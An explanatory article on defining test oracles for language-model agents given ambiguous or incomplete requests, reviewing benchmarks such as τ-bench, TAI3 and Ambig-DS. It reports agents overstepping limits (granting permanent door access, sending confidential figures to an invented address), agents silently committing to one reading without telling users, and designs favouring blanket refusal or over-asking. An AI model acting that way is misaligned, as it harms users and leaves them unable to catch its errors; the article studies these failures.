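# Valid or underspecified? Defining the test oracle when several outcomes would satisfy a user's request

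## What a test oracle is and why several acceptable outcomes are a problem for it

A test oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether software behaved correctly on a test case. For a program that squares its input, the oracle is trivial. If the input is 3, it accepts only 9. An oracle is harder to define for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar, a customer database or a door lock. People give the agent requests in ordinary language, and these requests leave details open. Often the user does not care how the agent settles them, and the agent should proceed without asking. At other times the user cares but forgot to say so, and proceeding without asking can do harm. To score the agent, a tester needs a rule that separates these cases, even though the wording of the request may be much the same in both.

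### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* challenged what she called the oracle assumption, the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct. Her counterexamples include programs written because nobody knows the answer and programs that produce too much output for anyone to check. In both cases a correct output exists, but the tester cannot determine what it is. *Drift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses "oracle assumption" for a different premise, that users' instructions are always clear and correct.

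*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), formally defines a test as a sequence of stimuli and observations, and an oracle D as a function that maps such a sequence to true or false. It also defines a ground truth G, an oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can write down except in trivial cases. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that it passes only sequences that should pass. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it passes every sequence that should pass. Real oracles generally lack at least one of these properties.

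Barr and colleagues list several sources from which a tester can get D: formal specifications, artefacts such as an earlier version of the same program, and obvious signs of trouble such as a crash. When these aren't enough, a human has to judge, drawing on informal expectations and norms. Requests to agents mostly need this human judgement, because nobody writes a formal specification of "let my guest in tomorrow", and an agent can get it badly wrong without crashing. The user knows what would be acceptable but is usually absent when the test runs.

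The definition of D allows an oracle to accept many different behaviours. In practice, the easiest oracle to build compares the output with a single stored expected output, and this works for most conventional software. It works poorly for agents, whose correctness Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same query can produce different but equally acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable can change with the phrasing or with who is asking. For example, a product manager and a technical lead may want different things from the same question.

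A test oracle for a language model faces two separate difficulties. One is that the model's output can vary from run to run on identical input. To address this, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, distinguish atomic oracles, which judge a single execution, from aggregated oracles, which judge a set of repeated executions. They examined six open-source testing frameworks and found none with an explicit mechanism for aggregating repeated runs of the same input. The other difficulty is that more than one outcome may be right. Aggregation doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable before anyone can count them. Even if an agent booked the same meeting room out of three on every run, the tester would still have to know whether the other two were acceptable.

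### Realisations, acceptable sets and reference outcomes

A request is what the user asks for, in the user's words. A realisation is one concrete way of carrying it out, such as a particular set of tool calls or a particular program. The acceptable set contains every realisation the user would accept. The reference outcome is the single outcome that a benchmark's evaluator accepts.

Benchmark builders know that the reference outcome may not match the set of acceptable outcomes, and some work hard to prevent this. In *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. A user simulator, here a language model working from a hidden instruction, plays the customer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applies testing terms to this set-up: the tasks are the test cases, the agent is the system under test, and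 the reward function, the code that decides pass or fail, is the oracle. The reward function compares the final state of the database with the state that a reference sequence of tool calls would produce, and checks that the agent's replies contain certain strings.

This kind of comparison is fair only if one final state is right. Yao and colleagues therefore write each hidden instruction so that it "guarantees only one possible outcome". One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The instruction adds that, if only one of the two is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. Without that clause, either choice could be defended. An unstated payment method would cause the same problem, since the simulated customer might name a different card on each run. To remove such ambiguity, the researchers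 ran an agent on the task, read the transcript, tightened the instruction and repeated the process until no ambiguity remained. They made more than 40 trial runs for each shop task. Scoring is quick and objective because the ambiguity of ordinary requests is removed before the test begins.

Studies of unclear requests reintroduce tasks with several acceptable outcomes, but usually keep the original evaluator. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six vaguer variants of each of 48 fully specified tasks, and judges every variant against the original intended task. In one case, a request for an exact count of the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary of it. An agent that returns a word count fails, although it has arguably done what the new wording asks. This design is sensible for measuring how much lost information reduces performance, but the score no longer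 shows whether the agent did something the user would have rejected. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks with the same structure, explicitly calls the intended interpretation a "protocol convention" and uses it only for scoring, since no agent could recover it from what it sees.

### Two requests with the same shape

In the first example, a user tells an agent that controls a smart lock to give a guest access "tomorrow" but mentions no hours. The lock's tool, GrantGuestAccess, takes the guest's identity, a start time, an end time and a flag for permanent access. The agent fills in the whole day. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), who present the case in *INTENTEST*, a testing framework later renamed TAI3, judge that the agent should have asked for the hours.

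In the second case, a user tells an agent to book any free meeting room on the floor. Three rooms are free, and the agent books one of them.

The two requests look similar because each leaves a value blank, the hours in one and the room in the other, and each has several realisations that fit the words. Yet most people would want a question about the lock and would find a question about the room tiresome, because the acceptable sets differ. The user who said "any" left the choice of room to the agent, so all three bookings are in the set. The user with the guest probably knows the hours of the visit, perhaps from two until four, but did not state them, and would not accept many of the time windows that fit the words.

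But both judgements depend on circumstances. A host whose sister is staying the week may be happy for her to have access all day. If twelve people are coming to the meeting and one of the free rooms seats four, a user who asked for "any" free room did not mean that one. Which outcomes are acceptable depends on the user and the situation, and the agent knows only part of each.

Asking the user also works only if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that a user holds but did not express from requirements that the user does not know about. In its running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, so a plain retry charges the customer twice. Asking the user may not reveal this, because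 the user has not read the logs.

Both examples differ from requests that the agent cannot or should not carry out. Feng and colleagues describe a user who asks for weekly recurring access on the same lock. The tool has no such setting, and the agent granted permanent access instead. If every room on the floor is taken, the room request has no realisation either. In other cases a realisation exists that the user would accept, but it would break a rule or go against another person's interests, as when the only way to get a room is to cancel another team's booking. More detail from the user would not by itself make these requests fit to carry out. The agent should decline, or explain the obstacle and offer something else.

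### Ambiguity and missingness

Requests can be unclear in two ways, which have several names in the literature. Huang and colleagues call them ambiguity, where the words support several reasonable readings, and missingness, where the request omits something the task needs. The full version of their sales-report task names the authoritative data source. The ambiguous version refers to the available sources, and the missing version gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report.

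*QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models ask the right question, places ambiguity and missing information at different stages of understanding. Ambiguity arises in parsing, when a sentence could translate into more than one problem. A value can also be missing from a problem that is otherwise clear. For example, "Janet had some eggs and ate one; how many are left?" has only one reading, but nobody can answer it without knowing how many eggs she started with. *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (2025) calls a question incomplete if an ideal answerer returns no answer, and ambiguous if it returns more than one.

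*QuestBench* and *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, use "underspecification" only for missing information and distinguish it from ambiguity, while *AM-Bench* uses the word for both. The wider sense suits the question of what an agent should do, because either missing information or ambiguity can leave the answer unclear.

Across 20,160 runs, Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered agents' success more than ambiguous information did, whether the unclear part was the goal, the context or the constraints. The agents got no reply to any question they asked, and the evaluator still required the original outcome. Part of the gap may therefore be because agents with less information had more possible outcomes to guess from.

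The distinction is also less clear for agents than Janet's eggs suggest. An equation with an unknown in it cannot be solved until somebody supplies the value, but a lock tool accepts any end time the agent enters. The missing fact then becomes a choice among realisations, which from outside looks just like the choice among rooms. The lock request could be called ambiguous, if "tomorrow" might mean the whole day, or incomplete, if it gives a date and omits the hours, but neither label determines whether the agent should have asked.

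### Two ways for an oracle to be wrong

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) states that an incorrect oracle "can reject valid behavior or overlook a defect". Both errors are easy to produce with the two examples and one stored reference outcome.

Suppose the tester's reference for the room request is the corner room, and the agent books the one beside it. The evaluator then fails the agent for a legitimate choice. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the oracle is incomplete. To prevent this, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in the checklist for benchmark builders in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that, where an evaluator compares final states, the ground truth should include every state a successful agent could reach. Three rooms are easy to list, but nobody can list every acceptable version of a program or a report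 in advance.

Suppose the reference for the lock is access all day, and the agent sets those hours without asking or telling the user. The agent passes by a lucky guess, since it had no grounds for choosing those hours, and the same habit would give a different guest access for twenty hours too long. The pass rewards silent commitment, which means acting on one reading of a request without telling the user that there were others. If the tester counts only the final state of the lock as behaviour, the pass is correct, but if behaviour includes how the agent reached that state, the oracle has missed a defect and is unsound.

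Lucky guesses are common enough to distort scores. Stoisser and colleagues gave five agents tables with two equally plausible, neutrally named columns to predict, and a prompt that did not settle which one was meant. The agents built their model on the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of the tasks. Random guessing would produce much of the remainder, but the evaluator counts it as skill. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for MediQ, a medical test in which the model is supposed to ask for missing patient details. A mid-sized model got roughly 60 to 70 percent of the cases right from the incomplete opening information alone.

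A similar problem arises when the agent should refuse a request. Some *τ-bench* tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Checking only the final state therefore cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

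Reducing one error increases the other. If the oracle accepts any time window that fits "tomorrow", it correctly passes the room agent, but it also passes the lock agent's guess every time. If it instead requires the agent to ask a question whenever the request could be carried out in several ways, it fails the lock agent's guess, but it also fails the room agent for booking a good room without asking.

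### Five views

Researchers have proposed or built into their benchmarks at least five rules for drawing the line.

- The tool's interface settles it: a request is underspecified when it leaves out, or leaves vague, a value that the tool needs.
- Any second reading is enough: if the request and the data at hand admit more than one interpretation, the agent should ask.
- Openness is freedom: every outcome that the request permits should pass.
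- Only consequential ambiguity calls for a question, meaning ambiguity whose readings lead to outcomes that differ in ways the user or others would care about.
- The agent should infer what the user left out, from the request and from whatever it can find in its surroundings, and the tester should judge it on whether the result meets the real need.

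## The view that the tool's interface settles the label

A tool's documentation lists its parameters, the values a call must or may include, and gives the type and range of each. On this view, the tester labels a request by comparing it with the documentation. If the request supplies every value the tool needs, the agent should act. If it omits one of these values or gives one only vaguely, the request is underspecified and the agent should ask. If it contains something the tool cannot accept, the agent should refuse.

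Such a rule is a tiered oracle, which expects a different kind of response for each class of request. It is attractive because nobody has to guess the user's acceptable set, which is private and usually unrecorded. The label comes instead from the parameter list, which somebody wrote before the test and for another purpose. For many parameters, the resulting label is clearly right. For example, if a user asks a banking agent to send money to the landlord and gives no amount, the agent should not pick one.

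The interface also lets testers count the kinds of request they have covered. ToolEmu, an older benchmark built on simulated tools, has four test requests for the smart lock's GrantGuestAccess call. Feng and colleagues sorted the possible requests for that call into 19 groups. ToolEmu's four requests covered all four groups in which a value is missing or vague, one of the six valid groups and none of the nine invalid ones. A tester without a list of the groups could easily miss that gap. The list is also easy to redo when a tool changes, because a program can read the new documentation. Most agent benchmarks assume that users' instructions are clear, as *Drift-Bench* points out, so an easy way to produce unclear and impossible requests is useful in itself.

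### How TAI3 builds a test

The most detailed version of this view is *TAI3*, a framework by Feng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025). It sorts requests into three classes. The failures in the table come from agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Class | The request | Expected response | A failure on the smart lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Supplies values the tool accepts | Carry it out | Asked to let Tom in for an hour from 10:00 the next day, the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist |
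| INVALID | Contains a value or option the tool does not accept | Reject it or warn the user | Asked for weekly access, the agent granted permanent access |
| UNDERSPEC | Leaves out essential information | Ask the user | Asked for access "tomorrow", the agent granted the whole day |

To generate tests, the framework first has a language model divide each parameter's possible values into equivalence classes, a technique from conventional software testing. A tester expects the software to treat all values in a class alike, so testing one value from each class is enough. For a parameter that takes a month as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, 0 and 13 are invalid, and "last month" is ambiguous. For a bill-payment tool with five parameters, the model produced 25 classes. A payment amount, for instance, could be a positive whole number or a positive decimal (both valid), zero or negative (both invalid),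 or missing.

Each combination of a parameter, a class and a group is one cell in a grid. For each cell, a language model writes one everyday request, called the seed task, and the framework records how the agent should handle it.

Seed tasks are simple, and agents often get them right. The framework therefore has a model reword each one to make an error more likely without changing what the user wants. In a separate query, a model checks whether the new wording still matches the original intent, and the framework discards rewordings that fail. Feng and colleagues argue that checking a wording against a known intent is easier than working out the intent from scratch.

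Running an agent is slow, so a small language model then ranks the surviving rewordings. The score of a new wording *u′* is the log-probability that the model assigns to the original intent *I* given that wording, computed as the sum of log P(*I*ᵢ | *u′*, *I*₍<ᵢ₎) over the intent's tokens (words or pieces of words). The framework tries low-scoring wordings first because the intent is harder to recover from them. It also stores successful rewording strategies, such as pretending to hesitate between two options, and reuses them on other tools.

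Feng and colleagues formally define a test as a search for a rewording that preserves the user's intent but changes the agent's sequence of tool calls. They treat any such change as a violation of that intent, which is reasonable if only one sequence is right. But if three rooms are free and the user asks for any free room, an agent might book the corner room under one wording and the room next door under another. The calls differ, but both bookings satisfy the request. The framework also compares the agent's response with a recorded expected outcome, which could in principle list all three rooms, but the INTENTEST paper gives no rule for writing that record when several outcomes are acceptable.

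### What the error rates measure

Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tool calls with 233 parameters in finance, healthcare, smart home, logistics and office work. Their main measure is the error-exposing success rate, the share of cells in which the framework found at least one error within a fixed number of attempts. Across these five domains and agents built on three models (Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the rate ranged from 51 to 83 percent for VALID cells, 46 to 85 percent for INVALID cells and 51 to 82 percent for UNDERSPEC cells. A simpler method, in which the rewording model only reflected on its failed attempts, found errors in somewhat fewer cells. The framework also found errors in agents built on stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

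They also don't show how often the agents failed. The framework had five attempts per cell, and it used wordings selected as likely to cause trouble. If an agent failed each attempt independently with a probability of 19 percent, the chance of at least one failure in five would be 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65 percent. An agent could therefore handle four out of five deliberately awkward requests correctly and still have an error-exposing rate in the sixties. The rate is a good measure of how well a testing tool finds faults, which is what Feng and colleagues designed it for.

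The tool's interface also doesn't fully determine the denominator. Documentation determines which parameters exist, but a language model sets how many groups each one has. In the comparison with older benchmarks, the prompt instructed the model to avoid creating too many groups and to settle on a reasonable limit. Another model or prompt would produce a different grid and perhaps a different rate for the same agent.

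For office tools, all three agents had their highest rates on UNDERSPEC cells, between 72 and 82 percent, well above their rates for valid and invalid requests. The agents may have been worse at noticing gaps in requests about email and to-do lists. Users may also care less about some of the missing values, in which case filling them in was often acceptable even though the oracle counted it as an error. The rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because the label came from the interface and nobody asked what a user would have accepted.

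### Where the interface gives the wrong label

When Feng and colleagues divided up the parameters of older benchmarks, they left out the UNDERSPEC class for any parameter that accepts an empty value. This avoids pointless questions, such as whom to copy in on an email, but it also lets the tool's designer decide which requests count as underspecified. If the lock's manufacturer made the end time optional, so that leaving it blank meant unlimited access, the host's request would no longer be labeled underspecified, even though the host would face a greater risk than before and there would still be reason to ask.

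The meeting room shows the opposite error. If the booking tool requires a room number, a user who asks for "any free room" has not given one, so on this view the agent should ask which room, although the user has already said that any will do. A tool designer can prevent this by making "any" a permitted value. *Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) does this in a system that turns requests about where to run software into formal requirements. The permitted locations are edge (small computers close to the users), cloud (a data centre), both and any, and the system records "any" if the user does not mention a location. The instructions to the model also supply default units, such as gigabytes for memory.

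This is probably the best way to repair the interface view, and it works where designers can predict which choices users will be happy to leave open. The designer of a general booking tool cannot predict this, because the choice of room matters for some meetings and not for others.

Relative dates are hard to label consistently, even within one paper. Feng and colleagues give "last month" as an example of an ambiguous value. Yet one of the successful rewording strategies they list replaces a specific appointment date with a relative one, and the framework treats the intent as unchanged. Asking which date the user meant would be right under the first treatment but wrong under the second. The interface cannot settle which treatment is right, because it only requires a date in a certain format. "Tomorrow" usually picks out one date once the agent knows today's, but "last month" could mean the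 previous calendar month or the past thirty days, depending on the conversation.

Another of the listed strategies replaces a clear preference for a travel class with vague words that suggest more comfort. A traveller who wants "something more comfortable" might mean premium economy or business class, which have very different prices. If the seed task named business class, that is still the expected answer. To avoid changing the request too much, the rewording prompt requires that a person could still work out the intent after careful reasoning, and the intent check removes candidates that seem to have drifted. However, the model that performs the check is given the answer, and a vague phrase looks clearer to a reader who knows what it is supposed to mean. The ranking step then favours wordings from which a small model cannot recover the intent. Some of the errors found in VALID cells may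 therefore be sensible responses to requests that had become underspecified.

Labeling requests by the tool's interface can also confuse a formatting problem with a problem in the request. In the bill-payment example, the model classed a date written as 06/15/2025 as invalid because the tool requires 2025-06-15. A program that passed the first form to the tool would get an error. But the user's request is still valid, because there is no fifteenth month to make the date ambiguous, and converting dates is the sort of work people delegate to an agent. It would be unreasonable to reject it. The right label depends on whether the agent can turn the user's words into a value the tool accepts, and a list of accepted values isn't enough to determine that.

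A value missing from the request may also be available elsewhere. Feng and colleagues tried their method on Proxy AI, a commercial email assistant. A user asked it to find an email with financial projections and reply to Sarah with the information she had requested, but did not give Sarah's address. The assistant invented one and sent confidential figures to it. Under a strict reading of the interface, the request would be underspecified because an email needs an address. Feng and colleagues expected the assistant to reply to the message from Sarah already in the inbox. They are surely right, and the behaviour they expected depends on what the agent could find out as well as on what the user supplied.

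Finally, some interfaces have no parameters that correspond to a user's choices. Feng and colleagues also tested Self-Operating Computer, an open-source agent that works by clicking and typing on the screen. A user who was going out for coffee asked it to answer the latest unread emails. The agent answered the email that was open, which had already been read, and told the sender that the user had "decided to stay". The tool calls contained screen coordinates and text to type. Users don't supply screen coordinates, so a list of missing parameters would be useless, and the tester has to start from the request.

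### Asking, refusing and taking the strictest reading

Even when testers agree that a request is ambiguous, they disagree about what the agent should do. Feng and colleagues expect it to ask a question, while Islam and Calheiros expect it to refuse. Islam and Calheiros's dataset contains 716 requests, of which 195 are invalid because they are ambiguous, conflicting, malformed or unsupported. One ambiguous request is to deploy a database "somewhere sensible, with enough headroom and generally good performance", for which the correct output is an empty list of requirements. Islam and Calheiros explicitly reject a best-effort guess, although in their summary of failures they describe the response to such a request more mildly, as flagging the request. Their system refused 98.5 percent of the invalid requests when it ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

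The treatment of location makes this stricter than it first looks, because a user who leaves the location out gets "any", while a user who asks for somewhere sensible gets nothing. This is somewhat logical, since a person who leaves something out may not care about it, but a person who uses a vague word has shown that they care without saying what they want. Feng and colleagues lose this distinction by putting missing and vague values in the same class.

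*CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) takes a third approach, for the files of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents. The system turns each instruction into a program that blocks or reports actions that break it. One such instruction is "Use pnpm", which names a tool for installing the software libraries a project depends on. This could forbid only npm, the most common alternative, or also yarn and bun, and it could apply to every folder or only some. The system blocks all three everywhere. The argument for this strictness is that a developer can lift a mistaken block, whereas a missed violation may stay in the code.

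In Sharma's experiment on 300 bug-fixing tasks, the strict checks did not make agents less useful. Agents that received feedback from the checks fixed 57.3 percent of the bugs, compared with 53.0 percent for agents that had only the instructions. Their final code was free of violations in 88.3 percent of tasks, compared with 67.0 percent for the other agents. But the same checks measured the violations, so an agent that followed a narrower, reasonable reading of a rule would have counted as breaking it. Human annotators upheld about 83 percent of a sample of 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code. A language model had also compiled the instruction files from explicit rules in each project's documentation, so the experiment may have contained few instructions as open as "Use pnpm".

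Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone is available to answer questions. Feng and colleagues assume an agent in conversation with its user. Intent Engine passes its output to other software, so it returns the problem to a person by refusing. Sharma's agents work unattended for long periods, which would be pointless if they stopped at every unclear rule. All three settings use the same label, "ambiguous", but it doesn't determine the response.

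The strictest reading also suits prohibitions better than requests to act. An agent that avoids yarn unnecessarily can usually install the library another way. But the strictest reading of "tomorrow" might be a single hour, and the guest could arrive to find the door locked. The choice among three free rooms has no strictest reading.

Other schemes draw the classes differently. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), an early scheme for robots, sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. It estimates how uncertain a language model is about a command, then uses the robot's situation to decide whether an uncertain command is ambiguous or infeasible, and asks a question only if it is ambiguous. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that the available tools cannot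 help. *Learning to Ask* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoisyToolBench, which separates four kinds of faulty instruction: those that lack key information, could refer to several things, contain errors or go beyond what the tools can do. Wang and colleagues prompt the model to ask the user whenever an unclear instruction prevents it from proceeding, so an incorrect value can lead to a question, whereas Feng and colleagues would expect a rejection or a warning.

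*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff et al., 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, ranks abilities instead of requests. Its scale for dealing with unclear goals has five tiers, and an agent at one tier should also have the abilities of the tiers below. At the two lowest tiers, the agent recognises and refuses tasks it cannot do. At the third, it notices that required information is missing. At the fourth, it questions the user until the goal is fully specified, and at the fifth, it asks mid-task when something unexpected happens, such as an airline's website being down.

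The examples show how easily a checklist of details leads to over-asking, where the agent asks when it should have acted. After "book a flight", the fourth-tier agent asks about the route, the time, the airline and the ticket class. It can't book a flight without knowing the destination, but many travellers don't care about the airline. D'Oro and colleagues partly correct for this elsewhere in the framework by wanting agents to learn a user's preferences so that they need to ask less. They also tie questions to uncertainty that "could alter the outcome", but this condition is still very broad, since choosing one available room over another also alters the outcome. Neither this framework nor the three classes of Feng and colleagues sorts unclear requests by how much harm a wrong guess would do, as other tiered schemes do.

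### What "reject" can mean

The word "reject" covers several situations that call for different responses. The interface reveals some of them and not others.

| Reason to refuse | Example | Does the interface reveal it? | What could make the request acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible at the moment | Every meeting room on the floor is taken | No, the agent has to check | Another time or another floor |
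| Unsupported | Weekly access on a lock without that setting | Yes | A different tool, or the nearest option the tool offers |
| Malformed | A payment dated 30 February | Yes | A corrected value |
| Contradictory | The computer with both the highest and the lowest memory use | Often | Dropping one of the demands |
| Harmful | Letting someone into a home to threaten a person who lives there | No | Usually nothing, because the objection is to the purpose |

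Feng and colleagues use INVALID mainly for unsupported and malformed requests, and leave harmful ones out of scope because harm has to be defined for each domain. D'Oro and colleagues also handle harmful requests separately, under the safety part of their framework. They distinguish tasks that are impossible for a given kind of agent, such as asking a search engine to fold laundry, from tasks that are impossible because of what the particular agent can observe or do.

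Islam and Calheiros have separate names for unsupported, ambiguous and conflicting requests. To detect conflicts, their program records the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit that the user has set for each quantity, such as memory use. It rejects the request if the lower limit exceeds the upper one, since no value can satisfy both, or if the user wants both the maximum and the minimum of the same quantity. The program is more lenient about location. If the user asks for edge in one part of the request and cloud in another, it records "both". The user may have wanted both, or may have made a mistake that the program could have caught by asking.

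These differences matter for an oracle because a bare refusal is often a poor response. When a request is contradictory, the agent usually needs to ask which demand to drop. When a user asks for weekly access, a useful agent would offer to grant access for the coming visit. Islam and Calheiros count an invalid request as correctly handled if the system produces no requirements. That is a sensible safety condition for software that feeds other software, but a program that did nothing would pass every such test, as it would on the impossible tasks in *τ-bench*.

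Harm most needs to be judged separately from validity, because a harmful request can pass every test the interface provides. A request to give a named person permanent access from tonight supplies a correct value for every field of the lock's tool. It is VALID in the sense of Feng and colleagues, even if the person is a former partner whom somebody in the house has good reason to fear.

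## The view that any second reading makes a request underspecified

A tool's designer writes the parameter list before the user makes a request, so the list cannot show what that user left unclear. Another view is that a request is underspecified if it has more than one possible interpretation given everything else the agent can see, such as files, data and earlier messages. On this view, the agent should ask when several interpretations remain and act when there is only one.

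### Counting the readings

Stoisser and colleagues state this rule formally in *Ambig-DS*, their benchmark for data-science agents. An agent receives an observation *o*, which consists of a prompt and a data package. Before building a predictive model, it must choose a framing, which specifies what to predict and how to measure success. *C*(*o*) is the set of framings consistent with the prompt and data. The agent should ask if and only if this set has more than one member, or |*C*(*o*)| > 1.

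The set of possible readings depends on the data as well as the wording, so an agent can sometimes narrow it by checking the available files. "Predict the price" has two readings if the table contains both a purchase price and a resale price, but a note in the same folder may show which one the team uses. The rule applies to the readings that remain after the agent has checked.

In *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) call a question incomplete if an all-knowing answerer would give no answer, and ambiguous if it would give several. In their example, one child is 4 feet tall and a second child's height is the square root of that. A machine answers +2 or −2, but the all-knowing answerer gives only +2 because heights are positive. The question is therefore not ambiguous, and the machine's extra answer came from a lack of common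 sense.

Taken literally, the definition has a problem, because an answerer who knew everything would also know what the asker meant and would hardly ever need to give two answers. The definition is useful only if the answerer knows everything about the world but doesn't know what the asker meant. Nobody can consult such an answerer, so Naik and colleagues also propose tests based on the transcript of a conversation. If the model responds with a question and the user answers it, the original question was possibly incomplete. If the model answers and the user then adds a further statement, the original question was possibly ambiguous. These tests are easy to apply, but the labels depend on how the model tends to respond. For example, if a model never asks questions, the tests will never label a user's question as possibly incomplete, however much information is missing from it.

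### Clean work on the wrong task

The main argument for asking whenever a second reading exists is that a wrong guess can be very hard to notice. An agent that predicts the wrong column still writes code that runs, trains a model and produces a file in the right format. Stoisser and colleagues call this an unflagged misframing. The person who receives the file sees no error message and may use the predictions for months. Asking a question takes little time by comparison, especially before a job that runs for hours. Under this rule, the agent also doesn't have to estimate how much the user would mind a wrong guess.

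*Ambig-DS* tests how often agents make this mistake. It contains 51 tasks with an unclear prediction target, adapted from the DSBench benchmark, and 61 with an unclear measure of success, adapted from MLE-bench. Each task comes with its original, fully specified version.

To obscure the target, the researchers rename the correct column val_1 or val_2 and give the other name to a decoy. They build the decoy in three steps:

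1. They select the input columns that are least related to the real target and combine them into one score for each row.
2. They rank the rows by this score and hand out the real target's values in that order, so that the lowest-scoring row gets the lowest value. The decoy then contains exactly the same values as the target but follows different inputs.
3. They add noise until a standard model can predict the decoy about as well as the target. In 40 of the 51 tasks, the gap between the two was at most 0.05.

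Statistical rules and language models were also used to check whether any clues to the target remained. They picked the real column in 49 to 63 percent of tasks, never reliably better than chance.

To make the measure of success unclear, the researchers edit only the prompt. In a task to detect cacti in aerial photographs, the original prompt says that the score depends on how well the agent ranks the photographs by probability. The edited prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", which leaves it unclear whether the agent should submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

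Language models and human reviewers then applied a checklist with four requirements:

- At least two framings are reasonable.
- They remain plausible after a look at both the prompt and the data.
- The choice between them changes a decision that a competent solver should make.
- The edit has removed nothing else that the task needs.

The table gives the results for the 51 tasks with an unclear target. Scores run from 0 to 1.

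| Model | Score, full version | Score, ambiguous | Score, one question allowed | Wrong target, ambiguous | Wrong target, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

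The agent could ask one question of up to 50 words before it started modelling. Another language model, which knew the intended framing, replied truthfully but revealed the target only if explicitly asked. Real colleagues are less reliable, so the recovery in the table is optimistic, although recovery might be higher with a longer conversation.

Leaving out the measure of success lowered scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09, and asking one question recovered nearly all of the loss. Agents optimised a wrong measure in 5 to 18 percent of runs. In another 8 to 49 percent they made no real attempt and submitted something like a constant prediction. Asking the question nearly eliminated wrong measures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made no real attempt in 33 percent of runs with or without it. Ambiguity can't be the main cause of failures that persist after the agent learns which measure to use.

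Agents could not ask questions in the ambiguous condition, but they could have warned the user in their final message, and they almost never did. Gemini 3 Flash noted in its working that the target was unclear in 64 percent of runs, but it did not invite the user to correct its choice in any of those runs. No model invited correction in more than 4 percent of runs. Still, "silent" is a little strong for some of these cases. GPT-5.4 named its choice in 65 percent of its final answers, and a user who reads that the agent predicted val_1 at least has a chance to object. When the measure of success was unclear, four of the five models never mentioned an assumption.

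Stoisser and colleagues then varied the instructions about asking. When the prompt simply allowed one question, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about every task, clear or ambiguous. A stricter prompt told agents to ask only if they could not work out the answer themselves, and warned that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. With that prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94 percent of the unclear targets and none of the clear ones, which is close to what the rule requires. GPT-5.4 asked about only 33 percent of the unclear targets and never about an unclear measure of success.

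### What answers are worth in software work

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that asking questions helps. The study used GPT-4o to rewrite the 500 real bug reports and feature requests in SWE-Bench Verified, all from Python projects, as vaguer summaries. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the last setting, the prompt required agents to ask the user questions.

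Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74 percent compared with working from the summary alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

Agents were much worse at noticing that they needed to ask. In a separate experiment, they received either a full report or a summary, and asking was optional. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, correctly distinguishing the two in 89 percent of cases when the prompt strongly encouraged questions and 74 percent when it was neutral. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B did so for more than 90 percent of the full reports. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

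The detection scores also need careful interpretation. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define a request as underspecified if the missing information would prevent an expert from creating a successful solution, not by how many readings it has. Many of the summaries may not meet that definition, since agents solved some of them without help. Claude Sonnet 4 did so by exploring the code at length, and Qwen 3 Coder by drawing on what seemed to be prior knowledge of the projects. Yet the detection test treats asking as the correct response to every summary. It also covers only the first three turns, so an agent that investigated for longer before asking was counted as having missed the problem.

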